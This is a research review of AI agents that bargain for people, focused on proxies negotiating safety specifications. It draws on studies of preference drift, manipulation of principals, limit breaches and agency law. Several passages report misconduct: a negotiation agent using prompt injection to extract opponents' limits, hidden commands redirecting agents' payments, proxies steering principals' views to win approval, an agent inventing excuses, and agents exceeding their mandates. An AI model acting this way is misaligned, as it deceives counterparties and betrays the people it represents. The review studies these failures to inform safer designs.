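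More recent measurements show that drift depends heavily on the model and the subject. *ContextEcho* (2026) put 25 test questions to models at 12 points in long coding sessions. In one session, run with 23 models, average drift ranged from none to 0.83 points on what appears to be a three-point scale. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the internal activity of three older open models to track drift, and found that it was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations mostly stayed stable. Bargaining over how much risk of death is acceptable is probably closer to philosophy than to coding. However, both studies measured departures from the model's usual assistant character, and a proxy could keep that character while conceding things its principal would refuse.

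Training can reduce the problem. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for agreeing with their assigned persona and with their own earlier statements. This cut inconsistency by more than 55 per cent when the models played a patient, a student or a chat partner. But a proxy could be perfectly consistent and still have misunderstood its principal from the start.

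### Concepts nobody asked about

Version control can flag the clauses that a new concept such as home batteries affects, but it can't show what a principal thinks about that concept. A patient who has always rejected outages of over an hour may not mind a longer one if her battery lasts all night, or she may worry about neighbours who can't afford a battery.

No study seems to have measured this kind of drift directly. The nearest evidence comes from active-learning simulations by Keswani and colleagues, some of which hid features that the simulated people used in their choices. As more features were hidden, the learned preferences became less accurate and choosing questions cleverly helped less. The simulated people already had preferences about the hidden features, but a real patient may have no view about shared batteries until somebody asks her, so a proxy may have nothing yet to predict.

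This gap is easy to miss, because the proxy can still answer every old question correctly.

### A proxy that changes its principal

A proxy that reports back can also change what its principal wants. Suppose a patient's proxy sends her a weekly summary of the talks, and its developer trains it to earn her approval. It could gain more approval by persuading her to accept longer outages than by winning a stricter limit. Her views would then move towards the deal, and she and the proxy would seem to match better than before if somebody compared them. Even honest reporting can have this effect, for example if the proxy tells her that everyone else has accepted eight-hour outages.

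Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. Most training methods use one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from situation *s* to situation s′ after the AI takes action *a*. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can be good in one state of mind and bad in another. The AI's action also affects which state of mind comes next:

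T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it changes him so that he scores each later exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores he gives at each step will therefore show him the theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, even though Bob would have forbidden this if asked beforehand.

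The obvious remedy is to decide which version of the person the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, and each has a flaw:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her view at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Her view at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her view at the start | It can lock her into old views, or lead her to a result she comes to hate |
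| The views she would have held without the AI | The AI can't help her reach better views, and may still gain by influencing her |
| Her view at each moment, provided the AI leaves her views as they would have been | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her view of the next step only | Quick manipulation such as clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| One view that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
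| Every view she could come to hold, each with a veto in favour of inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The difficulty remains even if the AI knows all her possible preferences perfectly. When those preferences favour different actions, somebody has to decide which ones count. The mathematics can't settle this, because good and bad influence can have the same structure. For example, a patient might relax her demands because her proxy misled her or because it correctly explained how her battery works.

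The veto in the last row suits bargaining badly, although it sounds like the safest option. Suppose a manager and the factories have a total of 1 to divide, and the factories need at least 0.5. The manager would need at least 0.3 after reading her proxy's reports and at least 0.6 without them. A deal is possible under the first view but not the second, so the veto would end the talks. The old control room would then keep running, which may be the most dangerous outcome.

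Carroll and colleagues use toy examples, which show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Nobody appears to have measured how much a bargaining proxy's reports change its principal's views.

### Re-elicitation, expiry dates and spot checks

Scheduled re-elicitation means questioning every principal again at fixed intervals. It can detect a change of mind and, if somebody has updated the questions, a missing concept, but it can't undo influence on a principal's views. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not free a person from a locked-in view, because she will sincerely state that view again.

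Repeated measurement is also a burden on participants. Of the 1,227 people in the 2025 kidney study who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed three or more sessions and 132 completed all five, even though they were paid $12 an hour. People with more at stake might persist longer, but a seriously ill patient might not. Each new round also gives a principal who wants a tougher proxy another chance to exaggerate, by claiming to have changed her mind.

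Each round of measurement is more useful if it includes a follow-up question about changed answers. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues gave AI advisers an answer about risk that differed from the client's previous one. When the adviser asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice averaged 1.9 percentage points, compared with 33.5 without the question. The advice still followed the new answer when the client confirmed it. Unlike the scripted clients, real people often won't know which answer they meant.

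Organisers could also ask fewer questions by asking only when something relevant changes. *HorizonBench* (2026) collected ratings of the same 52 items in seven surveys, two weeks apart, and asked participants about major events in their lives. A similar scheme could send a patient a few questions when her treatment changes, or when engineers add a concept to the world model that affects one of her clauses.

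An expiry date ends a proxy's authority over a clause unless the principal renews it. This limits how long any error can last, including one that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't detect errors. Renewal takes little effort, so people may renew without checking. If they forget to renew, they lose their representation, and the other side may gain by stalling until that happens. Somebody would also have to decide what happens to the clause while the principal has no proxy.

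In a spot check, the organisers repeatedly ask a proxy the same few questions. *SPASM* (2026) does this after each turn of a conversation and measures how far the meaning of each answer has moved from the first. These checks can run at every software update and throughout a negotiation without involving the principal. They detect changes in the model but not in the principal. A general measure of meaning might also miss the difference between "six hours" and "eight hours", so a bargaining proxy would need questions with exact answers.

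Checking whether a proxy has drifted takes more of the principal's time because her own answers vary. If she departs from her usual choice on 15 per cent of hard questions, a proxy that reproduced her usual choices perfectly would still disagree with her on about three questions out of 20. A proxy that had drifted might disagree on five, but the perfect proxy would disagree on five or more about one time in six. With 200 questions, the expected disagreements are 30 for the perfect proxy and 50 for the drifted one, and the perfect proxy would almost never reach 50 by chance. At 200 questions each, every check of 40 principals' proxies would require 8,000 answers.

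None of these checks would show whether a proxy had changed its principal's mind. To find out, the organisers would need principals' answers from before the first report and a comparison group of principals who receive no reports. If only the principals who read reports moved towards their proxies' positions, the reports would be the likely cause. But the comparison group would not know what deals their proxies were making for them.

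## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for people

A proxy that predicts its principal well can still bargain badly for her. Researchers have tested bargaining more directly by letting AI agents haggle over cars, rents, salaries and, in one experiment, people's own belongings. The results bear mainly on the agent design, because a solver does not haggle.

Most of these experiments measure how much an agent wins for its principal rather than its fidelity to her. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, defends this standard and compares the agents' deals with those that game theory predicts for rational bargainers. The comparison distinguishes between agents that create value, agents that give it to the other side, and agents that destroy it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none. An agent that wins more than its principal would have won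 herself does well by this standard, but Jarrett and colleagues would call it unfaithful.

### Keeping to a limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave AI agents a simple mandate, a limit on price. The buyer's agent had a budget and was told to reject any price above it, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and was told not to sell below it. The two haggled in plain language for up to 30 rounds over a real product, such as a car, a house or an electronic device, but no money changed hands. Nine models played both roles against one another, bargaining over 50 products with five budgets that ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost.

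| Model | Buyer's agent went over budget | Seller's agent went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Buyers' agents overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. At the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides, so the only correct response was to walk away, but Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5 per cent of the time. The agents had been given their exact limits, so these breaches differ from those of a proxy that has misjudged its principal's fallback.

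All nine models are old, and the worst figures come from the weakest of them, so current models would probably break a stated price limit less often. But keeping to a limit is a different skill from bargaining. o3 was the best bargainer overall, yet it overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini may have had fewer chances to overspend because it closed fewer deals than most models, but o3 also closed few deals.

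*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) describes a system in which separate software checks every message an agent drafts before the other side sees it, so the principal need not rely on the model's obedience. If the agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and the supplier asks for $62,000, the system refers the decision to a person. The agent also can't start bargaining until it has filled in enough of a checklist. For example, a hiring agent that knew four of six required facts about a candidate would have to ask at least one more question before discussing pay. Zhao and Li leave testing the design to future work.

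### The side with the better agent

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a weaker agent costs its principal. They started with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, then replaced one side's agent with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. In the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, weak sellers got prices 7 to 14 per cent lower, while weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. They also tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

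Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar advantage with real goods and owners. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees. Its AI model Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded with one another on the office messaging platform. Nobody could intervene, and deals did not need anyone's approval.

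Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, everybody's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People would exchange goods based only on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't know which market that was or how the markets differed. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

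In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that Opus may also have been better at finding promising trades, in which case these figures overstate its skill at haggling.

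Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the problem remains because a company can still offer better and worse models at different prices. Solving it would require narrowing the gap between the two sides' agents.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) got a different result in *Agentic Interactions*. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bigger bonus if their agents won more of it, and they could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked. The wording of the instructions explained about 63 per cent of the variation in results, while better models made little difference.

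Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste or attitude to risk shouldn't have affected the instructions. Yet participants' characteristics, which the agents didn't know, explained about 17 per cent of the variation. According to *Agentic Interactions*, results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and some traits had the opposite effect. An agent therefore doesn't simply pass on its principal's bargaining skill, since someone who bargains well in person may write poor instructions.

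In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The two results are compatible because Anthropic looked at one kind of instruction from a short chat, whereas Imas and colleagues had people write and test a whole strategy.

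An earlier competition also showed how much instructions can matter. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other one over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The entrants competed for recognition and free training.

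The overall winner's prompt told the agent to work out its own priorities, an acceptable range of prices and what the other side probably wanted before it made any offers, and to keep this analysis hidden. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won. Opposing agents also rated it among the most satisfying to deal with.

Another agent won even more for itself by cheating with prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that makes the other side's model follow new instructions. This made opponents reveal what they would be willing to offer, and the agent pressed them whenever they offered less. Opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

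Giving all principals the same model would therefore not make them equal bargainers. A factory owner who hired a specialist to write instructions could still out-bargain a patients' association that used the same model. The public body that trains every proxy by one audited procedure would also have to control the instructions or write them itself.

### Settling too early

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, examined agents that had to choose among many offers. In a simulated market with invented customers and businesses, each customer's agent looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor that offered everything the customer needed. The agent could question the businesses' agents, receive proposals from them and pay for one.

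When several businesses sent proposals, the customers' agents chose the first to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third, so a business gained far more by replying quickly than by making a better offer. Stronger models didn't reliably avoid this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which best resisted manipulation in the same study, took the first proposal every time in some tests.

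Customers also gained less when their agents had more choice. When an agent's search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of the poor proposals that came in early. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result is weak evidence of how it would perform with more reasoning, and even weaker evidence of how newer models would perform.

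In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a generous budget had a similar effect. Agents had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but those with more to spend tended to accept any offer within their budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller for the most generous budgets than for the tightest. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the list price. The stronger models, including o3 and both DeepSeek models, never overpaid in this way.

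The same problem could arise with the mandates people give their agents. Suppose the hospitals instruct their agent to accept nothing below 0.3, hoping it will get 0.5. If the agent behaves like a buyer with a generous budget, it may accept the first offer above 0.3. The hospitals could set the limit at 0.5 instead, but the agent would then reject a deal worth 0.4 even if the alternative was worth nothing to them.

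Some agents had the opposite fault and kept pushing for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until they ran out of rounds. Weak models with low budgets did this most often.

Readiness to agree was sometimes useful in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, who scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals, so they earned more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. But they got less from each deal than cold agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. Aggressive agents were also more likely to end up without a deal, according to Walsh's account of the competition for MIT Sloan.

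Warmth therefore helped because it prevented breakdowns. But hospitals with a good fallback may be better off with no deal than with the one on offer, and an agent that is keen to agree would harm them. Shao's simulated discussion groups also agreed too readily, so this may be a common fault of language models. However, every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, and other models may respond differently to a friendly opponent.

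### What principals thought of their deals

Project Deal has the best evidence on whether people approve of what their agents do, because the participants owned the goods and had to hand them over. They rated their deals close to 4 on average, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one or the other. Most would take part again, and 46 per cent would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, and they were spending money the company had given them.

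People represented by Haiku got worse deals but hardly seemed to notice. Deals by Opus scored 4.05 for fairness, and deals by Haiku scored 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the mixed markets, 28 people had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred the Opus set and 11 the Haiku set.

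The rankings are weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Even if 70 per cent of people would prefer the better agent's results, a standard significance test with 28 participants would fail to detect this about half the time. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because participants gave them with the results of all four markets in front of them. They could see what another agent had got for the same item, whereas a principal in a real negotiation sees only one result.

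Some of the agents' mistakes would matter more in a serious negotiation. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know his circumstances. Similarly, a patient's proxy might know how much she fears a blackout but not that she has bought a battery. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. This was harmless in an office, but in a bargain over a power grid, an agent that invented a broken generator would be lying on its principal's behalf about a fallback.

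### From prices to safety specifications

These experiments concern prices and private contracts, where a mistake usually does little harm and is easy to check. A safety specification has many clauses that affect one another, and the harm it is supposed to prevent may not happen for decades.

The advantage of having a better agent should persist after this change and could well grow. Bansal and colleagues found that the differences between models widened as their markets became more complex, and a specification has many more terms for a skilled agent to trade. The losing side would also find it harder to notice its loss. Suppose the hospitals' weak agent accepts a 2 per cent yearly risk of a major blackout when a stronger one would have got 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a blackout is about 82 per cent under the worse deal and 90 per cent under the better one. The hospitals would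 probably see no blackout under either deal, and so would have no reason to doubt their agent.

Limits would be harder to enforce, because an agent can stay within its mandate on every clause and still exceed it overall. For example, hospitals might accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a hospital loses power for over an hour. Under the current draft, the chance of a power shortage in any year is 1 in 10. If there is a shortage, the chance that a hospital is cut off is 1 in 10, and the chance that its cut lasts over an hour is 1 in 20. The overall risk is therefore 1 in 2,000 per year. The other side asks for smaller reserves, which would double the chance of a shortage, and for fewer repair crews, which would double the chance of a long cut. Either concession alone would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000, which the hospitals would accept, but both together would raise it to 1 in 500,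 twice their limit.

Software that compared each clause with the current draft would approve both concessions. A formal specification has an advantage over an ordinary contract here, because the verifier can calculate the combined risk before an agent signs anything. But the verifier can check that risk only against limits that the principal has stated formally. If a patient would object to losing power three times in a week but has never said so, her agent could agree to it without exceeding its mandate.

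Breach rates that are tolerable in a market would also be too high for bargaining over a safety specification. In Zhu's experiment, the most careful buyer agent went over its budget 0.36 per cent of the time. If 40 agents each had that chance of exceeding their mandates in a single negotiation, independently of one another, the chance that at least one did so would be about 13 per cent. At o3's rate it would be about 67 per cent. Real rates could be lower because current models are better, or higher because a specification is much more complicated than a price.

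Early settlement may be easier to prevent in talks about a specification than in a market. If agents favour the first draft they receive, a developer could gain by circulating its own draft before anyone else is ready. The organisers could prevent this by collecting every party's draft and releasing them all at once. Bansal and colleagues found that the order of businesses in a list of search results hardly affected the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the order of drafts released together might not matter much either. Too many options would still be a problem, which a bargaining solver is better suited to handle than an agent that reads proposals one at a time.

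Of these experiments, the tenancy and job negotiations in Vaccaro's competition are the most like bargaining over a specification, because they involved several issues and agents could give way on one to gain on another. Hospitals, for example, might accept more frequent outages if they were shorter. The winning agent's careful preparation helped it find such trades, which should be useful for a specification too. But the exercises assigned points to the possible terms, whereas a patient's proxy would have to estimate how many short outages are as bad as one long one. If that estimate is wrong, even an agent that is good at trading will make bad trades.

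Manipulation is harder to judge. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put false credentials, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden commands often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and some smaller models. Newer models may resist better, but attackers would also try harder if they could win a looser limit on a powerful AI system. Agents could be restricted to exchanging offers as clauses in the specification's formal language, which would leave little room for hidden commands. But they then couldn't explain why a clause matters to their principals, and other agents might need that explanation to find a trade. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents for related risks under pressure from institutions, including whether they protect their principals' privacy and respect the limits of their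 consent.

The principals' approval in Project Deal is the finding least likely to carry over. Participants could look at a bicycle and decide whether they liked it, but a patient can't judge a one-in-a-million clause that way. If people fail to notice that they overpaid for a bicycle, a patient's signature on a specification is poor evidence that her agent served her well. Researchers could provide some of the missing feedback by letting agents agree on a specification, running a simulated grid under it for thousands of simulated years, and showing each principal which blackouts followed and what a different agent would have obtained for her.

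## Who prevails when proxy and principal disagree

A patient who learns what her proxy signed, and what another proxy would have got for her, may say that she never agreed to the deal. The parties need a rule, before the talks start, for deciding whether such a deal stands, because the rule determines how much everyone else can rely on a proxy's signature.

### Four disputes over one clause

Suppose a resident's proxy accepts a clause that allows outages of up to eight hours in her district, and she objects. Her objection could have four causes.

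The proxy may have misread its principal. For example, a woman on home dialysis may always have refused anything over four hours, but her proxy learned "eight" from a badly worded question. Her word should prevail, because the proxy has standing only as an account of what she wants. The developer should correct the proxy, and the parties should reopen the clause if nobody has yet acted on it.

The principal may have changed her mind after the proxy signed. She was healthy then and the eight-hour limit suited her, but she has since started dialysis. The proxy represented her accurately at the time and the other parties did nothing wrong, so the clause should normally stand until the next revision, when an updated proxy can argue for a shorter limit. A humane specification would allow an earlier revision when someone develops a new medical need.

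A proxy may also disagree with its principal because it is acting on what she would want if she knew more. Suppose she fears for her dialysis machine, but the proxy has worked out that her battery would run it for ten hours and predicts that she would accept eight hours without power if she knew this. The obvious answer is to tell her. She may then accept, which ends the dispute, or still refuse, which shows that the prediction was wrong.

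Finally, she may regret a fair deal. She understood the clause and accepted it in return for fewer outages, and then a seven-hour outage ruined the medicines in her fridge. The clause should stand because she accepted that risk and the factories gave something up in exchange.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a proxy misread its principal or she simply came to regret the deal. A misreading is the best reason to reopen a deal, so a principal with regrets has an incentive to claim one, and she may sincerely believe it. The organisers could keep a copy of the proxy as it was when it signed, together with her earlier answers. If she had said she would accept an outage of at most four hours and the stored proxy accepts eight, it misread her. But if nobody had asked her about long outages, the record can't settle the matter, and that will often be the case for rare disasters.

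Some objections are noise. In the kidney experiments, people sometimes went against their own usual choice on hard questions. If the resident does so 15 per cent of the time, she will reject about one in seven of the hard clauses that reflect her usual view. The organisers could ask her again a week later and act only on a repeated objection. If her lapses are independent, she would reject such a clause both times only about 2 per cent of the time.

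### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated the same problem with elected representatives. A delegate does what her constituents tell her to do, while a trustee does what she judges best for them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol because he was going to lose.

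Hanna Pitkin argues in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and that someone who constantly defies people's wishes doesn't represent them, however wise she is. In Pitkin's view, a representative may depart from those wishes only rarely, and must then justify doing so in terms of the people's own interests. Suzanne Dovi explains in her *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on political representation that Pitkin wanted to preserve the tension between following people's wishes and departing from them, since both the representative and the people she represents need some independence.

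A proxy in the solver design has to rely on its training when its principal has given no instructions, for example about a three-day blackout. It is therefore not a pure delegate, even though it only reports how much she would value each policy. The digital twins that accepted a dangerous vaccine for people who had refused it were in effect acting as trustees, although nobody had appointed them.

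Burke's voters knew whose judgement they were getting, but a proxy's judgement may partly be its developer's. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest doesn't make it loyal. In their example, a user tells an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300, perhaps because the agent's company earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The user stays within budget and may never discover the loss. Desai and Riedl also point out that OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. In a bargain over safety, the specification could restrict an AI system belonging to the company that runs the proxy.

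One compromise is to let the proxy use its own judgement about facts but make it follow the principal's instructions about values. It could calculate how long the resident's battery will last but couldn't decide that she should worry less about dying. Facts and values aren't always easy to separate, since calling an eight-hour outage "safe" for her involves both a forecast and a view about how much risk is acceptable.

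### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. They say people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often incompletely, so a proxy may have no settled preference to find. They accept that an AI could sometimes serve a person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more or had thought for longer. This works if she only needs to learn a fact, but not if her values change, because her new preferences are then no better informed than her old ones.

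They propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or apply her preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. Under such a standard, the proxy would have to tell the resident about her battery even if it had correctly predicted her response.

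Negotiated standards could also govern the bargain itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up the answers would favour the model, but a fair standard might let copyright holders veto it. Dialysis patients could have a similar veto over long outages.

A defender of preferences could reply with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that everybody has the same beliefs about probabilities. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

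U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Under these assumptions, a system that follows norms and doesn't maximise any such sum must either break the axioms or sometimes go against a preference that everybody shares.

The theorem doesn't help much with the grid, however. People who disagree about blackout limits often don't share beliefs about how likely a blackout is. In the first example with the hospitals and the factories, the two sides' utilities add up to 10 at every limit, so a sum with equal weights is the same for all of them. With unequal weights, the sum is always highest at the strictest or the loosest limit. Choosing a compromise requires a further rule for dividing the gains, such as Nash's, and such a rule is itself a norm.

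A better reply is that norms also depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow that the copyright veto might simply be a policy everyone would prefer on reflection. People negotiating norms will have preferences about them, and might want proxies for that negotiation too. But the task is much smaller, since a few hundred representatives could meet to debate a dozen rules about what proxies may do, but never thousands of control policies.

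When people can't reach an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically agree to. This reopens the dispute over what the resident would want if she knew more. A prediction that she would agree is a poor substitute for her consent if she is available and says no.

### Choosing between two models of oneself

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let principals choose which model should represent them. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity for which Kahng and colleagues studied voting rules. Its dispatchers sometimes had to place over 100 donations each in a day and often did what was convenient, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The project began with 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, of whom 15 completed all the individual sessions.

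Lee and colleagues let participants build two models of their views. For one, participants repeatedly chose which of two organisations should receive a donation, and software estimated how much weight they gave to factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last delivery. For the other, they set the weights themselves. The researchers then showed them both models, with examples of each one's decisions, and asked which better reflected their beliefs. Each participant's chosen model ranked the possible recipients of each donation, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

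Comparisons make people think about a wide range of cases, while explicit rules give them full control and let them specify exceptions. Lee and colleagues intended people to alternate between the two, so that they could write a rule, see how it handled new cases and revise it.

Participants felt confident that their models represented them and considered the combined algorithm fair. In tests on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. But their confidence doesn't show that the models were accurate. Lee and colleagues warn that the method of building a model may influence the beliefs people express, so if the learned model and the written rules disagree, neither is a neutral check on the other. The project also exposed inconsistencies in the charity's own decisions, so when proxy and principal disagree, the principal may sometimes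 be the inconsistent one.

A developer could offer the resident the same choice by showing her which of ten sample clauses each model would accept. She would then make the final decision before the talks, when a mistake is easy to correct. The samples would be harder to judge than food deliveries, though, because they would include events she has never experienced. The food service's algorithm also only made recommendations to staff, with reasons attached, a safeguard that a bargaining agent might lack. The people who ate the food took no part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, much as a patients' association might speak for patients who have never seen its proxy.

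### What a signature commits the principal to

When a human agent signs a contract for someone else, its legal effect depends on whether the agent had authority. Actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including steps the principal didn't spell out. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells an assistant that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant spends $150 on a courier although two other services cost $100 and $75. The manager probably has to accept the bill, because he said it was urgent and set no price limit.

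A principal who gives an agent wide discretion may regret it later, but the agent's reasonable acts still bind her. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent. The same reasoning applies to a resident who regrets a fair deal that her proxy made within its mandate.

Apparent authority can bind a principal even when her agent disobeyed her. It exists if her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal. Suppose a hospital announces that its proxy speaks for it on outages, but privately tells the proxy to accept no more than four hours. If the proxy agrees to eight, the factories could hold the hospital to eight hours.

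The hospital could protect itself by publishing its limit, but the factories would then know the most it would concede. It could instead have a trusted third party check drafts against the limit and answer only yes or no. But if the factories can keep submitting drafts, seven well-chosen ones are enough to find the limit to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third party should therefore check only the final draft.

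Even if an agent had no authority, the principal can ratify the deal, which then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules, she must accept the whole deal or none of it. Her approval counts only if she knows the important facts, and the other side can withdraw before she gives it. These conditions would suit a safety specification, because they would stop a hospital from keeping the clauses it likes and rejecting the concessions it made for them. But it would be hard to ensure that a patient knew the important facts about hundreds of clauses that affect one another.

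Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They don't want courts to apply it directly to software, which cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws, also avoids treating the software as an agent. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. It makes an exception for actions that this person could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that. If the hospital's proxy suddenly accepted 30-day outages, the factories probably couldn't hold the hospital to them, but the hospital would find it much harder to escape an eight-hour limit.

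These rules apply only partly here, because they determine which party to a contract bears a loss. A safety specification also affects neighbours who never agreed to it, and winning a lawsuit after a blackout doesn't undo the harm. Whether the company that supplied the proxy should pay is a separate question.

### Stopping before the signature

Preventing disputes between a proxy and its principal is easier than settling them. In the design by Zhao and Li, which checks an agent's messages before the other side sees them, the agent may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals, but a person must approve any binding language. The system also refers a decision to the principal if something remains ambiguous or a safety problem arises. A second AI can criticise the agent's work, but the principal's corrections take priority over the second AI's advice. The system logs every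 decision, which would help people determine later whether the proxy misread its principal or the principal approved a disputed clause.

Zhao and Li note that software that looks for commitments in ordinary language can miss unusual wording. A formal specification would make commitments easier to detect. If a party could commit only by signing a clause in the formal language, nothing its proxy wrote in conversation would bind anyone.

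Something outside the model has to check that it stays within its limits, because a model may break a limit even when its instructions state that limit exactly. Some agents did this in the price negotiations run by Zhu and colleagues.

An escalation gate works only if something looks doubtful to the proxy. If the proxy has learned that the resident accepts eight hours when her real limit is four, a seven-hour clause will seem well within its mandate, and it won't ask her. As a remedy, Desai and Riedl suggest having an agent explain its understanding before it does anything irreversible. The proxy would tell the resident that it is about to accept seven hours because it understands her limit to be eight, and she could correct it before it did.

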